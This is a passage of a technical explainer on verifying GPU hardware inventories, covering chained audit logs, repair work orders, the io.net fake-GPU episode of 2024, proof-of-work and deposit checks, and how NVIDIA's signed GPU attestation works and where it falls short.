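Intel's Reporting Agent keeps a copy of everything it sends in an audit log on the server, by default for 90 days. The log is useful for checking what left the machine, but Intel describes an ordinary log file, which an administrator could presumably edit. The gpuid program can write its readings to a database that records when each reading was taken and when it was stored. A large gap between the two times could mean that somebody added the row later, or only that the network was down. Anyone with full control of the database could change both times.

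A chained log makes such edits easier to detect. Each new entry contains a hash of the previous one, and the operator adds entries without changing old ones. Suppose the first entry, from 2 March, lists the original eight GPUs, and the second, from 14 May, records the replacement of the fifth. If somebody edits the March entry in June so that the new board seems to have been there all along, the entry's hash will no longer match the one stored in the May entry, and anybody who recalculates it will notice.

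Someone who controls the whole log could rewrite the March entry and then recalculate every later one. To guard against this, the operator can regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as an auditor or a customer. Because that hash depends on the whole history, the outsider can later detect a change to any entry that existed when they received it.

The chain can't detect a false first entry. If the server's software reported eight invented serial numbers on 2 March, the log will preserve them, so the operator still has to check the first inventory against the delivery papers. The chain also can't reveal a reading that nobody entered.

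### Rented machines and approved repairs

A changed GPU is suspicious only if the operator expected it to stay the same, and on rented virtual machines that expectation is often wrong. Customers of managed services such as Amazon's EKS and Google's GKE run their work on short-lived virtual machines, and the physical servers underneath change over time, according to Ecosyste.ms' entry for gpuid. A customer might shut down eight GPUs on Friday and get eight different ones under the same node name on Monday.

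A baseline for each node would produce constant false alarms in this setting. The gpuid program instead stores the serial number, cluster, node, machine and time for every sighting of a GPU. Customers can then follow a GPU from one virtual machine to the next. If jobs keep failing on different machines, the records may show that the jobs all ran on the same faulty board.

The documentation includes a database query for GPUs that have appeared in more than one machine. On a company's own physical servers, these boards would be worth investigating, but on rented machines the results mostly reflect the provider reusing its hardware. Two machines reporting the same GPU at the same moment would be more suspicious, and gpuid's timestamps could help to reveal this. The customer would still have to rule out delayed readings and boards that share a serial number.

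The provider, or any company with its own servers, can do better because it knows about the repairs. In NVIDIA's Infra Controller, an administrator marks a server as "out-for-repair" with an incident number and a reason, and the controller stops assigning it to tenants. The repair team then claims that machine, does the work and records the outcome, according to NVIDIA's *Repair Tenant Workflow*. The controller either returns the machine to service or keeps it in quarantine. NVIDIA's *Health Alerts and Overrides* tells administrators to remove marks like "out-for-repair" when they close the incident, and warns them not to mark a machine healthy just to get past an unexplained hardware failure.

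An incident number shows only that somebody planned a repair. The work order also lists which board should be in the server afterwards. If the fifth GPU's hash changes on 14 May, a program can look for an order that was open for that server on that day and check whether it lists the fifth slot, …0415 as the old board and …0922 as the new one. If everything matches, the program records the change as a repair and makes the new hash the baseline. If there is no order, or the order lists a different board, the program raises an alarm.

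The program should compare the serial numbers directly for this step. A technician can scan the new board's serial number from its label before installing it, but not its UUID, so nobody can calculate a hash that includes both in advance. The technician should not copy the serial number from the monitoring software after installation, because the order would then match whatever board was in the server, including the wrong one.

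One repair can change several GPUs at once. According to NVIDIA's *Known Issues*, technicians replace a whole tray in some of the company's rack systems, and one of its command-line tools may keep listing the old GPUs afterwards with the location 0.0.0.0. A program that relied on that list could report that the rack had gained GPUs. NVIDIA recommends a different query that leaves out the removed GPUs.

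The operator should also keep the work order open until somebody has accounted for the old board, …0415, because a technician can install …0922 as instructed and still steal the old one.

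## io.net: a GPU marketplace that received false hardware reports

io.net is a marketplace where people and companies rent out GPUs they own, from single gaming cards to racks in data centres. It opened in November 2023 and pays suppliers through Solana, a cryptocurrency network. A supplier installs io.net's software, which connects the machine and reports its hardware, and customers can then rent GPUs one at a time or in clusters. io.net therefore keeps an inventory of machines that belong to strangers, and it can't send a technician to read the labels.

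In spring 2024, io.net displayed more than half a million GPUs in its inventory, but its chief executive later put the real number at about 12,000.

### March and April 2024

On 1 March 2024 io.net began a rewards programme for suppliers, which it planned to run until 28 April. According to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN protocol io.net unveils rewards program ahead of April token launch*, suppliers earned points based on the hours their machines worked, network bandwidth, GPU model and uptime. Many suppliers hoped the points would entitle them to free IO, io.net's upcoming cryptocurrency token.

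The number of connected GPUs then rose very quickly. Chief executive Ahmad Shadid said the new devices looked normal at first, as reported in CryptoRank's *Io.net CEO details recent Sybil attack and new security measures*. They formed clusters without trouble and sent valid heartbeats, the regular signals that show a machine is online. By early April, however, the team was already dealing with "fake workers". It sent heavy jobs to suspicious machines and banned those that couldn't finish, according to IO Content Hub's community page *Token and Reward Related News*.

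The false reports continued. In a post-mortem on 28 April, Shadid wrote that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect ten days earlier (The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*). Shadid called this a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many participants. Other suppliers had reported people selling "virtualized GPUs" for this purpose, according to a longer extract of the post-mortem that Chainspot published.

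Somebody also tampered with io.net's records, apparently on 25 April, the date its executives gave for an attack on the network. Two days later Martin Shkreli, a former drug-company executive, publicly challenged the company's GPU count.

### How many GPUs were real

| Number of GPUs | Who gave the figure | What it described |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.8 million | Shadid | Fake GPUs that tried to connect |
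| 564,306 | Shkreli, from io.net's own total | GPUs on the network |
| 120,000 | Shadid | GPUs that io.net had at first accepted as verified |
| 69,415 | Shkreli | An unexplained total that did not change |
| About 12,000 | Shadid | Real, active GPUs that could join a cluster |
| 11,107 | Shkreli | GPUs counted by hand on io.net's public explorer |
| 7,648 | Shkreli | GPUs shown when trying to set up a cluster |
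| 320 | Shkreli | GPUs that customers could actually rent |

Shadid's figures of 120,000 and 12,000 come from Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop*. The 120,000 GPUs had passed io.net's tests, but the company then found that people had cheated on the tests too.

io.net's chief strategy officer suggested that Shkreli had personal motives, in reply to a claim that Shkreli might launch a competing product. That matters little for the hand count, which is close to Shadid's own final figure. But both figures depend on io.net's data, and no outside auditor had confirmed either.

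The figure of 320 is much weaker, because real GPUs can be temporarily unavailable and many probably were that week. Shkreli argued that GPUs listed as free must not exist if nobody could rent them, according to ChainCatcher's *The real number of GPUs in io.net is a mystery?*. But io.net's security update required some suppliers to restart and update their software. GPUs without the update could not reach the service that recorded uptime, and the number of active connections fell from 600,000 to 10,000, according to ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件*. Shadid's 12,000 may therefore leave out some real GPUs too, though far fewer than half a million.

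Shadid resigned in June 2024, two days before the token launch. According to Blockhead's *Io.net CEO Ahmad Shadid Exits "Immediately" Two Days Before Token Launch* (2024), he mentioned unspecified allegations about the past and wanted to spare the company a distraction.

### False reports and altered records

io.net had two separate problems in the same month, though news reports often treated them as one attack. Hosts reported GPUs they didn't have, which made the inventory wrong from the start, even if the database worked perfectly. Somebody also altered records later, and the hosts that submitted those records may have told the truth.

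The tampering changed the device details shown on io.net's website. Shadid said outsiders could match device IDs to user IDs and used this to change the details without permission, Coinlive reported. He added that the changes did not affect access to the GPUs themselves. Protos described the same leak as a way to display fake machines on the explorer, so it may also have inflated the public count. io.net's system had apparently let anyone who knew the right IDs edit an entry, which is a mistake because knowing an ID does not prove that someone is authorised to make changes.

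Heavy jobs and computational tests help against false reports because a GPU that doesn't exist can't do the work. They don't stop an outsider from editing the entry for a real GPU, so io.net also needed security patches to control who could change its records. Suppliers' software now logs in with a token from the supplier's account. The token identifies the account that sent a report, but the report can still be false.

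io.net also changed its dashboard to show connected devices separately from those that had passed its test. This fixed neither problem, but customers could at least see how many of the GPUs were only claims.

A chained log like the one described earlier would have exposed the altered records, but not the false reports.

Even when a supplier reports its hardware truthfully, the device ID in io.net's records may later refer to a different machine. In April 2025 the company let suppliers replace certain Apple computers with newer models and keep the same device ID. The ID identifies a supplier's place in the marketplace, so an unchanged ID isn't evidence that the hardware is unchanged.

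### What a payment does to an inventory

A company that counts its own GPUs gains nothing by listing ones it doesn't have. If its inventory includes a board that isn't there, a job will fail or a technician will find an empty slot, which hurts the company itself. It worries mainly about boards that have gone missing.

A marketplace that pays suppliers for each GPU they report gives them a reason to report GPUs that don't exist. In AlphaGrowth's *IO.net's Quest to Build the Largest Decentralized Cloud Network* (2024), the transcript of a discussion on 9 May, io.net's strategy chief said that suppliers earn rewards even when nobody rents their GPUs. io.net aimed for these idle rewards alone to repay the price of the hardware in one to two years. If it met that target, a supplier who falsely reported a $30,000 GPU would earn $15,000 to $30,000 a year while spending almost nothing.

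Comparing inventories over time doesn't help detect invented GPUs, because whoever invents one can report the same serial number, model and driver version indefinitely. An invented GPU also never breaks down or leaves for repair, so its record may well be the most stable in the database.

io.net still pays suppliers every hour for making a device available, according to its *Block Rewards* guide. These payments began in June 2024, and that July io.net stopped them for one family of AMD processors after reports that people were adding these devices dishonestly. In the formula io.net has published in *Block Rewards*, a device's score depends mainly on a rating for its hardware multiplied by the number of processors. Whether anybody has hired the device makes very little difference.

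### The hourly computational test

Before the episode, io.net's main proposal for checking suppliers was a "proof of time-lock". According to *Business technical*, a page for developers, it was meant to show that a rented GPU was doing only the customer's work. This helps a customer who already has a real GPU, but it doesn't show whether an idle GPU exists.

io.net now tests devices with a puzzle that it calls *Proof of Work*, after the method Bitcoin uses. The device has to find a number that fits a pattern, such as a result with a certain number of zeros at the beginning. In Bitcoin's version, the computer hashes one guess after another until a hash starts with enough zeros. Suppose the hash must start with 40 zero bits. The device will need on average

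2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion guesses,

while the verifier needs only one hash to check the answer. At the SHA-256 speeds that Specops measured, an H200 would take about 73 seconds. An ordinary processor would take far longer, so a time limit can exclude machines that only pretend to have a GPU.

Speed alone is not enough to identify a model, because by the same figures the much cheaper RTX 5090 would finish in about 40 seconds. io.net also checks that the device has as much memory as it reported. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes and an H200 has 141, so this is a good way to tell them apart.

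According to io.net, the test verifies that suppliers offer real hardware "rather than simulated or virtual environments". This claim is reasonable for simulated GPUs, because software that imitates a GPU would be too slow, but it is too strong for virtual environments. A virtual machine with direct access to a real GPU can solve the puzzle almost as fast as a physical server, and io.net itself rents out such virtual machines.

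A correct answer shows that some sufficiently fast hardware did the work in time, but not that the hardware is in the machine that sent the answer, or that it is the same GPU as an hour ago. Recognising the individual chip would take a different kind of measurement.

An honest supplier can also fail the test. The search time depends on luck, and about one search in twenty takes more than three times the average. io.net acknowledges that a correctly configured device may occasionally run out of time. It also warns that old drivers can cause errors, that another job may be using the memory, and that Windows machines with more than three GPUs often fail. A single failure is therefore weak evidence of fraud and a reason to repeat the test.

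io.net doesn't run the puzzle on machines that customers have hired, because it would interfere with their work. The customer's own job then becomes the test, and a customer who gets no results will presumably complain. This safeguard disappears if the supplier and the customer are the same person.

io.net has also announced a partnership with FLock, an AI company that would supply challenges closer to real AI work. These would specify how a GPU with a given speed and amount of memory ought to behave, according to InvestingCube's *FLock and Io.net Partner on “Proof of AI” for Decentralized Compute Verification*. Such tests could make it harder to pass off one model as another, but the result would still describe performance and not identity.

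### Audits and deposits

A marketplace could save computing time by testing only a random sample of its GPUs. maryam and mike (2026), in *Capacity oracles*, show mathematically why this can fail when suppliers can create as many identities as they like. In their simplest model, each identity has the same small chance of an audit. Whoever passes gets a reward, and whoever fails loses nothing. With a 1% chance of an audit, a supplier with one identity will be chosen 1% of the time. If the same supplier registers 100 copies of the same hardware, the chance that at least one is chosen rises to

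1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The supplier can then use the real hardware to pass that audit, while the marketplace believes it has 100 times as much capacity.

A marketplace can take a deposit from suppliers and keep it when an audit fails, but maryam and mike show that this may not work if the reward is proportional to the claimed capacity. For example, a supplier with 100 GPUs might claim 500 in a marketplace that audits 10% at a time. An audit would usually test about 50 of them, and the 100 real ones could do all the work. If suppliers can split their claims into smaller and smaller pieces, they can make the risk of a failed audit as small as they like. maryam and mike suggest setting a minimum size for each claim, or paying a higher rate for larger ones.

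io.net is less exposed to this than the model suggests. Its hourly test covers idle devices generally, and nobody can claim less than one GPU. The timing still matters, because if tests take place at different moments, one real GPU could in principle answer for several. io.net tests devices again just before each hourly reward period closes, which should leave less room for this.

io.net also requires a deposit. According to *IO Staking*, suppliers must put down at least 200 IO for each card, and more for powerful models, so a server with eight H100s needs 16,000 IO. io.net can take part of the deposit if it finds that a supplier has faked hardware. The supplier has a month to contest the decision, and io.net presents its technical evidence.

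The deposit makes it expensive to invent thousands of GPUs, but it is less effective against somebody who reports a real GPU as a more powerful model, and the memory check is the better defence there. io.net gives the H100 an earning multiplier of 10 and the RTX 4070, a consumer card, a multiplier of 0.25. If the reward formula uses the same multipliers, passing off a 4070 as an H100 would raise the hardware part of the score 40-fold, while the deposit would rise only tenfold, from 200 to 2,000 IO.

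A supplier may also have a real GPU but secretly use it for something else. Since 4 November 2024, io.net has required devices waiting for customers to stay nearly idle. An A100, for instance, may use no more than 5% of its GPU capacity, according to *Device Utilization Threshold*. io.net can reduce the rewards of suppliers who break the rule, or block them.

### NVIDIA's attestation tools

For some of its machines, io.net now offers a check that doesn't depend on speed. Its *GPU Attestation and Verification Guide* explains how customers can run NVIDIA's attestation software in their rented virtual machine. The software sends each GPU a nonce, a fresh random number that prevents the reuse of an old response, and the GPU returns evidence signed with a key in the chip. The software then checks the signatures and certificates and compares the firmware measurements with NVIDIA's expected values.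 The process takes about 30 seconds.

io.net tells customers that a successful result gives them cryptographic assurance that all the GPUs are genuine NVIDIA hardware with unmodified firmware. For the GPUs that answered, this is a much better-founded claim than the one about the puzzle, because a supplier can't produce NVIDIA's signatures just by having a fast computer. The customer still has to compare the number of GPUs in the result with the number they are paying for. io.net also acknowledges that the check does not cover the security of the host, the data centre or the customer's own operating system.

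io.net's script can report success when a check has failed. If NVIDIA's software stops with a particular error while setting the GPUs' ready state, the script treats the checks as passed. It prints "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL" and lists the certificates and firmware as valid, without checking the actual verdict. io.net describes the error as a harmless timeout, and it may usually be one, but a failed check that ended with the same error would also appear as a success. It is safer to read NVIDIA's own result than to rely on the script's message.

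According to the guide, customers should expect H100 or H200 GPUs. io.net offers its confidential virtual machines on request, with models up to the newer B200. The scheme does not cover consumer cards such as the GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 4070, which io.net has also accepted from suppliers. For those, io.net still has to rely on the puzzle, the memory check and the threat of a lost deposit.

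## NVIDIA's signed GPU attestation: what a signature adds to a serial number

io.net can offer its customers attestation only because some NVIDIA GPUs can sign evidence about themselves. A serial number is just text, and any program that has read it once can repeat it. A signature shows that the GPU holds a secret key, and the GPU never has to reveal the key to prove it.

A digital signature uses a private key, which the holder keeps secret, and a public key, which the holder gives out. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. If a private key never leaves a chip, every valid signature made with it must have come from that chip.

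According to NVIDIA, attestation proves that "GPU hardware is genuine and running authentic NVIDIA firmware". NVIDIA publishes less about how the GPU produces this proof. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the process by intercepting the messages between NVIDIA's software and an H100 and comparing them with NVIDIA's patents and public documents. The H100 belongs to the Hopper generation, so some details may differ on newer GPUs.

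### The keys inside the GPU

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret, the device identity key, into fuses in each GPU's silicon. Nobody can change it afterwards. Gu and colleagues conclude that only one security processor inside the GPU can read the key, so a driver or an administrator can't copy it as they could a serial number.

The GPU signs its reports with a key separate from this one, called the attestation key. It calculates the attestation key pair at startup from the fused secret and measurements of some of its firmware, so a legitimate firmware update may change it. An operator who wants to recognise the same GPU for years should record its device identity instead.

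The GPU also checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware before running it, which should already stop modified firmware from running. Attestation adds evidence that a verifier outside the GPU can check, including which NVIDIA firmware release the GPU has loaded.

### Five certificates

Anybody can generate a key pair, so the verifier needs to know that a public key belongs to a real NVIDIA GPU. A certificate contains a public key and the signature of somebody who vouches for the key's owner.

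Gu and colleagues describe a chain of five certificates. The GPU uses its device identity key to sign the attestation certificate, which contains the public half of the attestation key. An NVIDIA authority called the provisioner signs the device identity certificate, which identifies the individual GPU. Above these are the provisioner's certificate, a model certificate and NVIDIA's root certificate, which the verifier trusts from the start.

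The GPU supplies the attestation and device identity certificates, but the driver supplies the other three. A compromised driver could send a fake root certificate and a whole chain beneath it with valid signatures, so the verifier discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy.

The verifier also checks with an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. Intel (2026), which runs its own attestation service, published a sample verdict in which the certificates for the GPU's report expire at the end of the year 9999. They last this long presumably because nobody can replace a fused key. If an attacker extracted one, NVIDIA's main remedy would be to revoke its certificate.

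### The nonce and the signed report

The verifier next sends the GPU a nonce of 32 random bytes. The GPU puts the nonce in its report and signs the report with the attestation key. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible nonces, so nobody could have guessed this one and prepared the signed report in advance.

This works only if the verifier chooses the nonce, or at least knows it is new. A server that chose its own nonce could submit last month's report with last month's nonce, and the two would match. NVIDIA's *Getting Started* guide to Corelib, a library for collecting the evidence, tells operators to always supply a nonce in production.

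The report contains 64 records, most importantly the hashes of the components and settings that the GPU has measured. It also identifies the driver and VBIOS versions. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its manifest service lists what these measurements cover:

- fixed hardware settings
- the firmware, including the VBIOS
- the state of the hardware after startup
- settings that change while the GPU is running
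- microcode that the driver loads onto the GPU
- signed data in a format that NVIDIA keeps to itself

### Comparing the report with the manifests

A hash is useful only when compared with an expected value. NVIDIA publishes the expected values in reference integrity manifests (RIMs), signed lists that it produces with each driver and VBIOS release. The driver and the VBIOS have separate manifests. IETF's *nvidia endorsement distribution api*, a wiki page about the service that distributes them, gives an example manifest for driver 535.104.05 on Hopper GPUs.

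The verifier uses the versions in the report to find the right manifests, checks NVIDIA's signature on them and compares the measurements with the allowed values. This corrects the main weakness of a version string, which is that somebody can edit the VBIOS and leave the string unchanged. In that case the verifier will fetch the manifest for the unedited version, and the measurements won't match.

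Many measurements in the manifests have generic names such as "Measurement_1". An operator may therefore learn that measurement 12 does not match without learning which part of the GPU it describes. A mismatch can also have an innocent cause, such as a memory repair that NVIDIA designed.

Either NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service or a verifier on the operator's own machines can make the comparison. An outsider learns little from a verdict produced by the server under inspection. NVIDIA's service signs its verdicts, so an outsider can check who issued them. When it checks several GPUs, the service adds an overall result that contains a SHA-256 digest of each GPU's claims. If someone attaches one GPU's claims to another server's result, the digests will not match.

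### Reading a verdict

A verdict is a list of separate claims, which NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* defines. The table shows the most useful claims, their values for the first Blackwell GPU in Intel's sample, and the question each one helps to answer.

| Claim | Value in the sample | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate status | Valid and not revoked | Is the GPU genuine? |
| Report signature | Verified | Is the GPU genuine? |
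| Nonce match | True | None directly; it shows that the report is fresh |
| VBIOS manifest | Fetched, signature verified, version matches | Is the GPU in an approved state? |
| Driver manifest | Fetched, signature verified, version matches | Is the GPU in an approved state? |
| Measurement result | Success | Is the GPU in an approved state? |
| Secure boot and debugging | Secure boot on, debugging off | Is the GPU in an approved state? |
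| Device identifier | A 48-digit number ending in 1204 | Is it the same GPU as before? |
| Overall result | True | Is the GPU genuine and in an approved state? |

The claims about manifests describe only the reference lists, so both manifests can be valid while the GPU fails the comparison. A GPU that matches a manifest NVIDIA never signed is the more dangerous case, because that match proves nothing. A program that reads the individual claims should therefore require a verified signature on the manifest as well as matching measurements.

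The certificate claims show whether a certificate is valid, expired, revoked or invalid, and NVIDIA adds a warning if it has only put the certificate on hold. The verdict has a separate nonce claim for the revocation check, which shows that the revocation response was also fresh.

When measurements don't match, the operator will want to know which ones. An early version of NVIDIA's format listed each mismatched record with the value from the GPU and the expected value. The current version is defined to include only success or failure, although Fleet Intelligence still has a field for the mismatched records.

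A check can also fail when nobody has touched the GPU. In the sample, the certificate for the VBIOS manifest expires in October 2027 and the one for the driver manifest in December 2027. If NVIDIA doesn't issue new manifests by then, an unchanged GPU could start failing the check. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists more common causes, such as timeouts and manifests that the verifier couldn't download. An operator should repeat the check after errors like these before suspecting an unauthorised change.

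The device identifier, which NVIDIA calls the "ueid", is the only claim in the table that can reveal a swap between two genuine GPUs of the same model. To detect such a swap, the operator has to keep a list of expected identifiers and check the identifier in every verdict against it.

### Linking the signature to a serial number

The device identifier doesn't appear on the board's label, in the purchase order or in the work order for a repair. Intel's sample contains neither a serial number nor a GPU UUID. NVIDIA's first version of the format included the UUID, but the definition doesn't specify whether the GPU signed it. The two later versions omit the UUID. The operator therefore needs a separate record that links each signed device identifier to a serial number.

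Fleet Intelligence's record of a server includes the device identifier, in the results of the integrity check, and the serial number, in the hardware inventory. Only the device identifier comes from signed evidence. The serial number comes from the host, so the record shows only that the same server supplied both. In a server with eight GPUs, the operator also has to work out which identifier belongs to which serial number. The inventory and the integrity check collect their data through different libraries, which may not number the GPUs in the same order.

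The operator can make the link more reliably when the boards arrive. A technician reads the serial number from a board's label, installs that board alone in a test server that the operator trusts, and requests signed evidence with a new nonce. Since no other GPU is present to answer, the operator can record the GPU's identifier next to the serial number. This is slow for thousands of boards. NVIDIA could do it with less work by supplying a list of matching identifiers and serial numbers with each shipment, since it presumably knows which chip it put on which board. An outside inspector would also have more reason to trust NVIDIA's list than one from the company under inspection.

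Once the link exists, it can expose a false inventory. Suppose somebody replaces the fifth GPU in the earlier example with another genuine one, and alters the host's software so that it keeps reporting the old identifiers:

| Reading for the fifth GPU | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number reported by the host | …0415 | …0415 |
| GPU UUID reported by the host | GPU-5e07… | GPU-5e07… |
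| Hash of the two identifiers | c802… | c802… |
| Overall attestation result | True | True |
| Signed device identifier | …1204 | …8465 |

An inventory that relied on the first three readings or a dashboard that displayed only the overall result would miss the swap. The changed device identifier reveals the swap because the host can't sign with the old GPU's key.

The signed identity belongs to the chip and the label to the board, so if a repair workshop moved the chip to another board, the operator would have to record the new pairing of identity and label.

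### Two uses of the same signature

NVIDIA first developed GPU attestation for confidential computing. In this mode, the GPU works with a protected virtual machine whose memory the server's administrator can't read. Before sending private data, software in the virtual machine checks the GPU's evidence against the driver and VBIOS manifests. If everything matches, the user can set the GPU to a "ready" state.

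Despite the name "driver manifest", NVIDIA's attestation doesn't directly check the kernel driver on the host. A user on NVIDIA's developer forum changed the driver's kernel module, loaded it and found that attestation still passed. According to a reply in the thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the driver measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. The reply's author is not identified, but the user's experiment and NVIDIA's own list, which mentions only "Driver UCodes" (microcode), both support this explanation.

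In confidential computing, the CPU can help fill this gap by signing measurements of the protected virtual machine, which can include the driver if the operator has set up the machine properly. Intel therefore prefers that its service check evidence from the CPU and the GPU together, and warns that GPU attestation alone doesn't provide a complete confidential-computing solution.

Fleet Intelligence uses attestation to check the integrity of servers, but only those that are not in confidential-computing mode, according to NVIDIA. Its agent collects the evidence through Corelib, a library that communicates directly with the GPU's firmware, according to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the library. The agent sends the evidence to the Remote Attestation Service, which returns a pass or a fail.

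The check works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. Fleet Intelligence also supports Hopper GPUs, but without attestation, according to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* guide. Unless NVIDIA extends the check to Hopper, its new requirement for neoclouds will produce no signed evidence for their H100s and H200s, and NVIDIA will have to rely on the serial numbers that the neoclouds' servers report.

Fleet Intelligence probably doesn't compare the driver's measurements either. NVIDIA's published fields for the integrity check include the VBIOS version and whether the service fetched the VBIOS manifest, but nothing about a driver manifest. NVIDIA also describes the manifests as part of VBIOS builds in its announcement of the service. The sample output from Corelib has no driver version, whereas NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its attestation command-line tool shows evidence that includes one. NVIDIA doesn't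 state outright that the service ignores the driver, so this is an inference.

The attestation doesn't measure the host's kernel driver, whichever manifests the service uses. The driver version on the dashboard therefore still comes from the host itself, even when the server has passed its integrity check. The GPU's startup checks should reject firmware without NVIDIA's signature. But an old firmware release with a known flaw also has a valid signature, so comparing its measurements with a current manifest would be a better way to detect it.

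An operator who automates the check should read more than the status. In NVIDIA's sample record, the status is "Verified", but the overall attestation result is false because of a software error. These are probably placeholder values, but it is safer for a program to require a true overall result, a recent check time and the expected device identifier. Since version 1.9, NVIDIA has called the integrity check a "verification check" in the API, although the old field names still work.

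### How often to check

By default, Fleet Intelligence runs its integrity check every 24 hours, and customers can also run it on demand. Suppose somebody installs a different GPU for six hours, starting at a random time, and then puts the original back. The chance that a daily check falls within those six hours is

6/24 = 25%.

If the same person does this on ten days, at an independent random time each day, the chance of catching at least one substitution is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. A single substitution that lasts more than 24 hours is certain to overlap with a check.

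These figures assume that the person doesn't know the schedule. Somebody who knows that the check runs at noon can make the change at one o'clock and reverse it by seven. To prevent this, a verifier can check at random times. If it makes r checks a day on average, each at a time that doesn't depend on the others, the chance of at least one check during a substitution that lasts d days is

1 − e^(−rd).

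With one check a day and a substitution lasting six hours (a quarter of a day), this is 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22%. The table compares both schedules for a substitution of this length.

| Average checks per day | Regular checks, random substitution | Regular checks, substitution timed to avoid them | Checks at random times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% | 22% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 39% |
| 12 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

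Random check times help when the usual gap between checks is longer than the substitution. For a six-hour substitution, a regular check every two hours is better, because the substitution can't fit between two checks, while random checks sometimes leave a gap long enough to miss it.

Customers can shorten the interval in Fleet Intelligence to five minutes, according to NVIDIA. A cluster with 8,000 GPUs in 1,000 servers would then run 288,000 checks a day. NVIDIA may limit how many requests its attestation service accepts, and Intel strongly recommends using an NVIDIA access key in production to avoid such limits. Customers could send fewer requests by keeping a longer interval and adding a check whenever a server restarts or returns after a gap in its reports, when a swap is most likely.

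If the host's reports are accurate, the hourly inventory will detect a six-hour swap without a signed check. The signed check matters most when somebody has altered the host, but that person can probably also read the agent's schedule, and can turn off its attestation in a settings file. A verifier that suspects the operator should choose the times itself, send its own nonce and treat a missing answer as a reason to investigate. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a public draft from an American non-profit research organisation, added a policy for attestation intervals in March and on-demand attestation in April.

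Each calculation also assumes that somebody compares the device identifiers and doesn't look only at passes and fails.

### Outside the signature

The evidence doesn't show what program the GPU is running, because NVIDIA's list of measured components covers hardware settings and firmware but not the customer's software. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by NVIDIA researchers, explains that even attestation methods that examine GPU programs usually check them only as they load.

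An attacker could make a robot with several AI models run the wrong one, such as a model that reports "no obstacle" on most inputs. A check for altered programs would still pass, because the model is unmodified. One prototype detects this by tracing which programs the CPU starts on the GPU and how they run. It assumes that the operating system and driver are trustworthy, so it wouldn't help an outsider who doubts the operator.

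The GPU's verdict also leaves out most of the server. The switches that connect GPUs have their own verdicts, as NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* shows, and the CPU needs separate attestation. No claim covers a device inserted between the GPU and the main board. Confidential-computing mode limits the harm such a device could do, because the GPU and the virtual machine encrypt most of what they exchange. But Gu and colleagues found that some control data remained readable, and that an attacker could alter it to reorder commands or make the GPU skip some. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

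The signature doesn't prove where the GPU is. A fresh nonce shows that the GPU answered recently, but the host relays the messages, so the GPU that answered could be in another server or building. NVIDIA collects the IP addresses of users of its attestation services, and Fleet Intelligence records an approximate location for each server. But an IP address doesn't prove the GPU's location, because customers can legitimately send the agent's reports through a proxy, which may be in a different country.

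Published research has also shown that people with physical access to a server can undermine this kind of evidence. Manufacturers respond that their designs don't aim to resist sophisticated physical attacks, and Gu and colleagues also list such attacks as outside the threat model for confidential computing on CPUs and GPUs. That limit is sensible for a customer who rents GPUs from a reputable cloud company, but it is more serious for an inspector, because the company under inspection has the servers in its own building and can spend as long as it likes tampering with them.

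Finally, the verifier has to trust NVIDIA. Anyone who controlled the keys that certify GPUs could certify a software imitation, and anyone who controlled the keys that sign manifests could approve altered firmware. NVIDIA also runs the services that issue the verdicts and report revoked certificates. Intel offers its own verifier to compare the measurements, but it still gets the manifests and the certificate status from NVIDIA. Outside researchers can't easily check NVIDIA's part, because most of the firmware is secret. Gu and colleagues couldn't establish which processor inside the GPU produces the report, because an NVIDIA talk named one and NVIDIA's patents named another.

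## The Hopper memory repair: a legitimate change that failed attestation

Some healthy Hopper GPUs have failed attestation because of an NVIDIA-designed repair. A Hopper GPU reaches its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) over many parallel channels. If a channel is faulty, the owner may have to return the board under a return merchandise authorisation (RMA). To avoid unnecessary returns, NVIDIA added a repair to the diagnostics that come before an RMA. The repair permanently switches off the faulty channel by programming fuses in the GPU. The GPU can then return to service.

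The GPU's signed measurements cover its fuses, according to the forum reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, so the repair changes what the GPU reports about itself. With drivers before 550.127.05, the new values did not count as valid, and a repaired GPU failed with a measurement mismatch. NVIDIA's advisory about the problem lists five affected drivers:

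- 550.54.14
- 550.54.15
- 550.90.07
- 550.90.12
- 550.113

The advisory's title stops at 550.90.12, so anyone who reads only the title will miss 550.113. NVIDIA recommends upgrading to 550.127.05 or later. It released 550.127.05 on 22 October 2024, according to NVIDIA's *Version 550.127.05(Linux)/553.24(Windows)* (2024). One of the affected drivers dates from 6 June, according to NVIDIA's *Version 550.90.07(Linux)/552.55(Windows)* (2024), so a customer who installed it that day waited four and a half months for the correction.

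The verifier compares the measurements, although NVIDIA describes the drivers as failing to recognise the repair. The advisory also lists the affected versions in the format NVIDIA uses for its driver manifests, such as "NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_550.90.07". The fault was therefore probably in the expected values for those drivers, and upgrading helps because the verifier then fetches a newer manifest.

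In August 2026, NVIDIA's index of attestation documents listed no other advisory of this kind. However, some newer GPUs, in the Blackwell series, have a related repair that replaces a failing memory channel with a spare one, according to NVIDIA's *RAS Repair*. The GPU does this when a memory bank that has already had two faulty rows replaced has another uncorrectable error. The driver logs the repair as XID 160, and it takes effect after a restart. NVIDIA doesn't mention any effect on attestation. Since no technician needs to start the repair, there may be no work order for it, so an operator should save those log entries with the repair records.

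### The same GPU with a different measurement

The table shows how the repair would affect the records for one GPU. The values are made up.

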